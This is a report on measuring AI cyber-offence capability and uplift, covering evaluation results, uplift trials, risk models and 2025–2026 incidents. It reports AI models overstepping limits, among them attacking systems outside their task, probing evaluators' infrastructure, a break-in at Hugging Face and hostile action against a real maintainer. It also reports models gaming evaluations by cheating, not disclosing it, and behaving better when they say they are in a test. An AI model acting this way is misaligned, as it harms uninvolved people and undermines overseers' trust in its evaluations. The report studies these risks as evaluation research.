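Luck is a much less likely explanation for the Zero Energy results. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would only lower the bottom of its interval from 74% to 65%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra differ clearly only in speed and cost. Neither model failed a completed run, so the results don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable.

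All of these intervals describe repeated attempts on the same network. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes show that it can reliably defeat Zero Energy, but they don't imply that it would defeat 76% of hardened company networks. Zero Energy might contain one weak spot that suits the model, which could let it succeed every time. AISI would learn more about other networks by running the model once on each of twelve different ranges than by running it twelve times on one, but this would be expensive if each range took five months to build.

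### Cheating

A model can also get a misleadingly high score by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Examples include searching the internet for a solution and attacking a system that isn't the target. AISI uses the word without assuming that the model meant to deceive anyone.

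AISI used an AI model to review the reasoning and actions of the models in its cyber tests. All five tested models sometimes tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed some cases. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, which suggests that training details matter as well as ability.

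Successful cheating inflates a score if nobody notices it. If all of GPT-5.4's detected cheating attempts had worked and counted as successes, about 14 percentage points of its score could have been false. AISI's published results should be far more accurate than that, because its staff read the test records to check for cheating. As far as AISI knows, cheating has not inflated any published result, though staff can correct only for the cheating they find.

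Asking the model is a poor substitute for this checking, because models didn't consistently report their cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. But human review takes time, and developers may want results quickly before a release. CAISI also found agents cheating in its evaluations and built a tool to search its old records for more cases.

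Cheating on a security evaluation can be evidence of ability. A real attacker has no rules to follow, and a model that breaks into the testing system has shown some hacking skill, though not the skill the task was meant to measure. In one case, after a mistake by the evaluators made a task impossible, the model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure from an outside service. It set off a security alert but did no damage.

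Cheating is harder to define in Zero Energy because it has no intended route. AISI disclosed the setup error and still counted the runs as successes. That seems reasonable, because intruders also exploit configuration mistakes in real networks, but the result is less useful as a measure of the stage that the error let the models skip.

Preventing cheating and accidents can also make a test less realistic. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests in the summer after agents in one of them acted against real people. By the start of October, it had resumed most testing with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A real attacker can use the open internet, so restricting access may make a model look somewhat less capable than it would be in practice.

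### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag by finding the closed model each one roughly matches and counting the months between their releases. In the summer of 2026, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The upper end of the 4-to-7-month estimate comes from tests on ranges. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which is a little less than seven months older. It kept pace with the stronger Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. The estimate therefore describes the best open-weight models and understates how far DeepSeek lags on ranges.

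AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence than the comparison on single tasks, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, soon got further than GLM-5.2. In a joint assessment in July, AISI and CAISI found that K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts (95% interval 2% to 40%). It reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes ran only selected tests, partly because of how K3 was hosted. Moonshot later released the model's parameters under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

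K3's average of 17 steps is close to Opus 4.6's 16, which implies a lag of about five months. Counting from the first success by any model gives a shorter lag, about three months behind Mythos Preview. The five-month estimate is the better guide because the average uses all ten attempts, while the three-month estimate depends on a single success.

If a lag of 4 to 7 months also held for Zero Energy, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and AISI cautioned that past lags don't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent large jumps by closed ones.

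Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI compared the cost of an attempt on a range that used 100 million tokens:

| Model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and someone who rents or buys computers to run a model would pay a different amount. The difference in cost also appears on single tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

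A low price helps an attacker a great deal if the model succeeds occasionally and nobody responds to its failures, as on The Last Ones, because the attacker can afford to keep trying. It doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

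## How much does AI add to what human attackers can do?

Uplift is how much a model would help someone who already has skills, tools and colleagues. The EU Code's wording about lower barriers to entry depends on it. Evaluators can't measure uplift by running a model alone on a cyber range, and very few researchers have measured it directly.

### Uplift is a difference

Uplift is what an attacker achieves with a model, minus what the same attacker would achieve with search engines, existing tools and any help they could hire. The achievement might be a success rate, hours saved or money saved. Whatever the unit, the answer depends on who the attacker is and what they would otherwise have used. These invented figures give the chance of completing one attack:

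| What the attacker uses | Novice | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine and ordinary tools | 5% | 80% |
| An older AI model that anyone can download | 30% | 84% |
| A new AI model | 35% | 85% |

The new model gives the novice 30 percentage points of uplift over a search engine but only 5 over the older model. The professional gains 5 points over a search engine and 1 over the older model. A novice with enough money to hire a specialist might already do better than 35%, in which case the new model would mainly save them money.

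A model's score when working alone does not measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a human attacker can do. A model that solves 90% of tasks alone may add almost nothing for a professional who can solve the same tasks, while a model that never finishes an attack alone might supply the one step a person was missing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses agents' scores on Cybench as a proxy for uplift to "human adversaries", although the agents worked without human help. Such scores approximate uplift only when the attacker would fail without the model and contributes nothing to its work.

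### Meta's trial in 2024

The direct way to measure uplift is to have people attempt the same kind of attack with and without AI. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) did this for Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the researchers' employer. They recruited 62 colleagues, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each spent an hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine for help, then an hour attacking a different machine with the model as well. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed, from surveying the machine to taking full control of it.

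Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, or 22% more, while experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The novices' result had a p-value of 0.34, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. No novice completed all four phases in either hour.

This is weak evidence of no uplift, because a study of this size could detect only large effects. Everyone used the model second, so practice from the first hour may have inflated the gain. People running late for meetings may have reduced it. Of the 31 novices, 22 thought the model helped them learn faster, but participants' impressions of its usefulness barely correlated with how much time they saved.

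### RAND's trial and its short life

AISI commissioned a larger trial from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges included three complete attacks of increasing difficulty.

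On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Uplift on the complete attacks was generally not statistically significant. An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, but the trial was too small to measure it precisely. For example, if 15 of 50 novices succeeded without AI and 24 of 50 with it, the gap would also be 18 points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 37 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, a trial would need about 110 novices in each group.

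The harder attacks were even less informative, because nearly everyone failed them with or without AI. The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each attack, which suggests that AI mostly helped them get started. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these figures leave out everyone who gave up.

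Safeguards also affected RAND's result. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Meta, by contrast, had given its volunteers an unmoderated model. RAND's figures are therefore closer to the uplift an ordinary customer would get, and may understate what someone could do with an unrestricted model.

RAND published the trial in late May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using models available in April. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The human participants in RAND's trial had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process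 got stuck.

This second test included no novices, and it replaced chatbots with an agent and older models with newer ones at the same time. One model also benefited from progress an earlier model had left on a target. Even so, the harder attacks went from almost impossible for people with 2025 chatbots to routine for anyone able to install the software. In this special case, a model's unaided score is a fair guide to uplift, because the person contributes little beyond the goal.

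The measured uplift also depends heavily on the baseline. If the control group has only a search engine, an agent that solves these challenges gives a novice close to 100 points of uplift on the harder ones. If the control group had the April 2026 agents, a later model would show almost no uplift, because the control group would already solve everything.

### Testers with an agent

The clearest uplift so far comes from a Chinese trial in November 2026. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in a copy of the same simulated network. Only its outer section was reachable from outside. Security experts scored each finding by severity. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person.

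| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Had a finding on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain. The share of participants who got into the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with AI, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 76 points, treating the two groups as independent. The highest score came from someone without AI, so individual skill still mattered.

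The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, but it never reached the internal network. A benchmark that counted only findings would not have shown this. Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together made progress that was difficult for either alone. They recorded 1,131 human interventions, and in nearly half of them people told the agent what to do next, which fits this idea. But the agent ran alone only once, which is weak evidence. If it had the same 65% chance of reaching the internal network as the people using it, a single run would fail about a third of the time.

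The participants with AI also made 505 attempts on systems they had no permission to test, compared with 8 in the other group. Criminals wouldn't care about permission, but for honest firms the result suggests that a human supervisor may not keep an agent to the systems it is allowed to test.

### Who gains most, and why trials are scarce

RAND's results tentatively suggest that novices gain more than technically skilled people, but a large contest suggests the opposite. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI-assisted teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot but less-skilled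 teams did worse. The contest did not assign AI to teams at random, so the teams that used it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Who gains most is still unclear, and the answer will probably change as agents need less guidance.

Other studies of people using AI are of little help in measuring uplift. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers recorded how participants worked with AI during a 24-hour university contest and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, but no group worked without AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares a single novice using AI with 29 people who had entered a competition the year before.

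Good trials are scarce partly because suitable participants are hard to find. Of Meta's 141 volunteers, only 62 were eligible and available and finished both hours of the trial. Professionals' time is expensive, and company employees or paid recruits may not behave like criminals. Researchers also have to guess the right difficulty in advance, since a task that everyone fails or everyone passes can't show uplift. Trials can't include some attackers, because no intelligence service will lend its best teams to a randomised trial. And by the time a careful trial is published, the models it tested may be two generations old.

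### Why a small gain in success can hide a large gain in harm

Even a perfect trial would measure only part of the change, because it fixes the number of people attacking. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts in a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $50,000 of damage:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times \$50{,}000 = \$1\text{ million}$$

Now suppose that AI makes attacks cheap enough for criminals to make 2,000 attempts, and raises the success rate to 3%:

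$$2{,}000 \times 0.03 \times \$50{,}000 = \$3\text{ million}$$

The damage has tripled because the success rate has risen from 2% to 3% and the number of attempts has doubled. A trial would need about 3,800 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the success rate. It would not detect the doubling of attempts, because the researchers decide how many attempts there are.

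### Google DeepMind's framework: which costs fall?

Attackers make more attempts when each one takes less time, money or expertise, so evaluators can also ask where AI reduces these requirements. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) take this approach for Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main risk is a drastic reduction in the resources needed for attack stages that used to require a lot of time, money or expertise. They separate capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

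Their method has four stages:

1. Choose a representative set of attacks. The team examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and settled on seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each type, meaning the stages that cost attackers the most. The team used records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate relative costs.
3. Test whether a model makes those stages cheaper, by measuring its speed, its reliability, the skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets.
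4. Combine the results into a score for how far the model changes the cost of attacking.

How much time a model saves an attacker depends on whether it speeds up the bottlenecks. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 80 to develop an exploit and 5 to write a deceptive email. A model that writes the email instantly saves 5% of the time, while one that halves the time needed for the exploit saves 40% without fully automating any step.

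The framework addresses a better question than a plain benchmark does, but its first application didn't fully answer it. The team ran Gemini 2.0 Flash alone on 50 CTF tasks linked to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. That result is now only of historical interest and, more importantly, it is a success rate, so estimating the hours or dollars a real attacker would save still takes judgement. The team also found that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected stages such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection, where AI might also save attackers a lot of work.

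### Putting numbers on the whole risk

The research organisation SaferAI led an attempt to estimate the total harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading intelligence services. For each, they multiply four factors:

$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

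They first estimate each factor for a world with little or no AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks come from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The estimators give a best guess and a plausible range for each factor. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together, which produces a spread of possible annual losses.

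Nine security experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They gave their numbers separately, discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates. The researchers had approached 43 people, and each participant had to make dozens of estimates, so repeating this for all nine scenarios was impractical. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

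Estimated harm with late-2025 AI was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and harm from amateur phishing rose the most. No single factor explained the increases, and more skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs. Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios. The researchers attribute this partly to a belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had, which excluded the very large losses that raise an average.

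The estimates depend heavily on whether human or simulated experts make them. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in harm, possibly more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed fairly well about the chance of success and disagreed mostly about quantities such as the number of attackers. If the human experts were more accurate, the other eight results, which came only from simulated experts, could be far too low.

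More fundamentally, no data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of the four factors. The calculation carries the experts' uncertainty through correctly, but it can't correct a mistake they share. The risk models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, and they leave out improvements in defence. The benchmarks became outdated quickly, too. The highest AI level in the risk models assumes success on every task, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached that on Cybench about two months after publication.

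Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The structure seems more useful than the numbers, because someone who disagrees has to say which factor is wrong and by how much. The structure also includes the number of attempts, which no trial can measure.

### Measuring help with fraud

AISI has tried a cheaper method of assessing AI misuse in fraud, much of which falls outside cyber offence. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) wrote long conversations in which a criminal seeks help with a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive or identity theft. The criminal is a non-technical person, a technically skilled person or an organised group. Law enforcement experts helped write the scoring rules, which cover whether an answer is ready to use and whether it gives better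 information than a basic web search would.

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 models. 88.5% of answers scored low on readiness for use, and 67.5% scored low on information. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and almost all of these came from open-weight models whose safeguards had been weakened or removed. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful to criminals.

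The web-search comparison gives this method a baseline, which most benchmarks lack. But no one attempted a fraud with or without the answers, so it measures the quality of the help, not what a criminal would achieve with it. The averages also understate the risk, because a criminal can choose whichever of the 14 models helps most. The results for models without safeguards therefore matter more than the average. The tests covered only text, although cloned voices and faked video obviously help with impersonation.

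### Should only the added risk count?

According to the marginal-risk argument, a developer should be responsible only for the harm that its model adds. If criminals can get the same help from a search engine or another company's model, withholding the model prevents no attacks and takes a useful tool away from everyone else. Meta reasoned this way about Llama 3. Wan and colleagues judged that its risks were comparable to those of other leading models, and that releasing it was therefore unlikely to make phishing, for example, more dangerous.

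As advice about a single release, this is hard to fault. The trouble comes when every developer follows it and the baseline includes everyone else's models. Suppose that ten models come out in succession, and each raises the expected harm from cyberattacks by 10% over what was possible with the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, but together they have multiplied the harm by about 2.6:

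$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

Two companies could each justify releasing a model by pointing to the other's. The baseline also rises quickly. AISI found that the best open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, so a model that a company considered too dangerous to release may add very little half a year later.

A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI compares harm with what was possible in about 2021, and SaferAI's models start from a world with almost no AI. But a fixed baseline can overstate what a new AI model adds by counting abilities that attackers already have and will keep whatever the developer does.

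The moving baseline suits deciding whether to release a model, provided that it includes only tools attackers can get. A rival's monitored service should count for less than a model that anyone can download, because the rival can ban users or withdraw the service. Hospitals and governments deciding how much to spend on defence need the fixed baseline, since they face the total threat regardless of which company added to it. Evaluators could report both by running three groups in each trial: one with search engines, one with the best freely available model and one with the new model.

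## What has been seen in real attacks?

Researchers who study uplift have to guess how real attackers would use a model. Records of actual attacks don't require that guess, but most are statements by companies and government agencies that keep much of their evidence private. By December 2026, these records covered a state-linked espionage campaign, a wave of automated intrusions that began in the summer, and several cases in which a model under test reached real systems that nobody had told it to attack.

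### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Hackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, from researching targets to gathering data to steal. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion, according to ISACA's *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups*.

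Those percentages measure the AI's share of the activity, which could overstate the labour saved if the hackers kept the hardest decisions for themselves. If the percentages did measure labour saved, a team that does 20% of the work itself could run five times as many intrusions with the same staff, and a team that does 10% could run ten times as many. The campaign also shows that California's definition of catastrophic risk could be hard to apply, because it is unclear whether a handful of decisions per intrusion amounts to "meaningful human oversight".

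Outside experts disputed the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check for the same intruders. CyberScoop reported that he also called the techniques "off-the-shelf". Another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed the announcement as "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

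Beaumont's point that the techniques were ordinary does little to weaken Anthropic's main claim, which was about how much labour the hackers had saved. The missing evidence is a more serious problem, because Anthropic held the records of what Claude did and outsiders could not check the 80–90% figure for autonomy. Press coverage also leaves the outcome unclear, since CyberScoop described the attacks as successful while heise online reported Anthropic's statement that it had prevented the attack. The campaign probably took place roughly as described, but the autonomy figure deserves less confidence.

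### From warnings to a "marked rise"

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, describes two cases from the first half of 2026, drawn from industry reporting. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack and got into several poorly protected devices. In June, investigators found that an attacker had built a laboratory in which AI agents tested malicious software against security products. The February case fits the concern about novices, although better passwords might have stopped it. The June case may matter more in the long run. Avoiding detection is the skill in which Irregular's tests found almost no progress between two generations of OpenAI models, and testing malicious software in private gives attackers a way to make up for that.

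On 22 June, the Five Eyes governments said in a joint statement that AI was already making intrusions more efficient, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The fullest public commentary on the following months comes from Britain's NCSC and reporting on its work. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 24 November, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

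The two observations can both be right, because the first concerned all cyberattacks and the second only those that used AI. If criminals who were already active switched to AI tools, the number of AI-assisted attacks would rise even if the total stayed the same. Martin's account of the announcement gives no figure for the rise.

The NCSC reported that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally built for authorised security testing that lets a general-purpose model run much of an intrusion. They often combined these frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The frameworks let them work quickly, persistently and cheaply, but the agency thought that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The activity was also "noisy", meaning easy to detect,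 though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

These attacks were much less advanced than the takeover of AISI's hardened range, but most attackers don't need that level of ability because so many organisations leave old weaknesses unfixed.

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* looks ahead to 2028. The agency's analysts draw on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, so outsiders can check only part of their reasoning. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" (roughly 80% to 90% on its probability scale) that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware will hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reports that the agency gives the same likelihood to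 China, Russia and other states routinely using AI in their cyber operations.

The infrastructure forecast could come true without the attack cutting off electricity or closing a hospital. A quickly contained infection at one water company might be enough. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, named China as the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied similar accusations.

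RUSI reported an earlier NCSC forecast that attackers would probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The autumn attacks look like an early form of this.

### The European Commission incident

The European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 19 November, after press reports. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". It was the first time the EU had reported an attack that used an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

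The incident reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. According to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so its own response probably caused some of the disruption.

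Politico reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX, one of the frameworks that worried the NCSC, but the Commission's spokesperson did not name it. CERT-EU has said publicly that several groups around the world have used ARTEX to automate their campaigns.

The developer of ARTEX released it in July, and criminals were using it by August. An FBI alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), gives the most specific public figures on harm. Attackers who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In another case, they compromised customers of a backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected organisations' accounts. The FBI did not say how many of those attempts succeeded.

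Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. An organisation that reviews security alerts only during office hours could miss an entire intrusion at that speed. The developer withdrew the original version in October, but others had already copied it, much as people can copy an open-weight model.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) soon described a wider problem, disclosing "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations (*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 2026). Like the NCSC, CISA saw attacks grow in speed and scale but saw no change in techniques. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts (Otto, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, 2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had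 targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

With this many agencies in agreement, they are probably right about the basic pattern. But their alerts came within a few weeks of each other and largely concern the same kind of tool, so the agencies may have relied on some of the same evidence. The attacks are clear examples of attack scaling, but they fit the rest of the EU Code's definition of cyber offence much less well. Most are hard to describe as sophisticated, because agencies stress how familiar the techniques are.

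### When nobody intends an attack

The evidence that a model can also cause harm without a malicious user comes from tests. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin's September article reports that most of them got in by basic means, so these incidents were due more to poor containment and ordinary security failings than to exceptional hacking skill.

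In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking benchmark. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks, during which it isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded its monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is more reassuring about the public products than about the company's own laboratories, because evaluators often switch safeguards off.

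In July, AISI ran a test that gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and no cyber safeguards. The model took hostile action against a real software project and its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted, but it paused its riskiest tests for a time.

AISI then replayed the scenario to learn why the model had attacked. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when researchers asked about it separately. This makes it harder to explain the incident as a misunderstanding about whether the target was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, so their better behaviour may not fully carry over to real work.

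These incidents show that a model can break into systems outside its task when nobody wants it to. They are weaker evidence that this would happen in everyday use. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the agents had been assigned to develop exploits and went beyond the limits of that task. An agent that began hacking while organising someone's spreadsheets would be much more alarming. That possibility still matters because companies now let agents work for hours with access to real accounts.

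### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. He reasoned that an exploit either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from. Defenders often have no such signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder.

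Mistakes are also more serious for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or an overly strict rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down. The European Commission's decision to take services offline illustrates how even a sensible precaution can leave staff without services they need.

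Chismon recommended that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat information, and judge riskier uses partly by how predictable and reversible they are. Martin reported that the NCSC is spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents, and £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy. Chismon thought such systems would take time to build and that organisations should not wait for them.

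Chismon's argument is compatible with the NCSC's expectation that defenders will keep the structural advantage. Attackers could benefit more than defenders from the first few years of capable AI, even if defenders hold the stronger position overall.

The best evidence for the defenders is the number of flaws they have fixed. Large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update. Every patch that people install removes an opportunity for attackers, but the total can exaggerate how much safer the software has become. Suppose that a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws and its maintainers fix 900 of them. If an attacker has separately found five of the original flaws at random, the chance that at least one still works is

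$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

If the attacker has found 20, the chance is 88%. This calculation is probably too pessimistic about flaws that AI finds, because attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same ones. Defenders therefore gain more by fixing those flaws first than by fixing flaws at random.

Formal verification could help defenders more than patching does. It uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. This work used to be so slow that experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system.

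A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including undiscovered ones, whereas a patch removes only one. But a proof covers only the property and conditions that its author specified. One of the proofs rules out crashes from memory errors in certain test programs, for any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. Proofs also can't protect a company whose employee gives away a password. Constantin reported that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

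On the evidence so far, attackers seem to have gained more against organisations that neglect basic security, while the makers of widely used software have gained a great deal from finding flaws in their own products before attackers do. Vetted access to the best models adds to the software makers' advantage. Whether the public is safer overall depends largely on how quickly everyone else installs their fixes.

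### Why incident counts are weak evidence

Incident counts do not settle how AI has affected real attacks, as the NCSC's figures show. In the year to August 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were "nationally significant". The agency had counted 204 nationally significant attacks in its previous annual review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'*. On these figures, the most serious attacks fell by 61% in a year when models became far better at hacking. Yet in April, more than halfway through that year, Horne had called the number of incidents "fairly steady". The fall may be real, or the agency may have changed how it classifies incidents. Either way, the count ended just before AI-assisted attacks began to rise.

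It is also difficult to tell whether an attacker used AI. A victim sees damage and traces on the network, and those traces can look much the same whether a person or a model chose the commands. Investigators are most likely to recognise AI tools that leave obvious traces, so attackers who use AI more quietly and skilfully may never be counted.

Better detection can also make AI-assisted attacks appear to increase. Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks a month and investigators recognise it in 5% of them, so they count 50. If an agency then publishes the signs of a popular tool and recognition rises to 15%, the count triples to 150 even though the number of attacks has not changed. The FBI published such signs for ARTEX in November, so some of the apparent growth in AI-assisted attacks after that could come from investigators knowing what to look for.

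People may also make the opposite error and blame hackers for ordinary failures. Skinner described widespread outages in the United States that autumn, and officials attributed most of them to technical problems.

Victims and agencies also disclose only part of what they know, sometimes for good reasons. The Commission's spokesperson argued that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered breaches (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

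| Source | What it disclosed | What it did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, November 2026 | Date of detection, use of an AI tool, some services taken offline | The tool, the attackers' apparent motive |
| CISA, December 2026 | "Numerous incidents" and the kinds of organisation affected | How many federal agencies |
| FBI, December 2026 | Campaigns since October against critical infrastructure | Which US agencies were targets, who was responsible |

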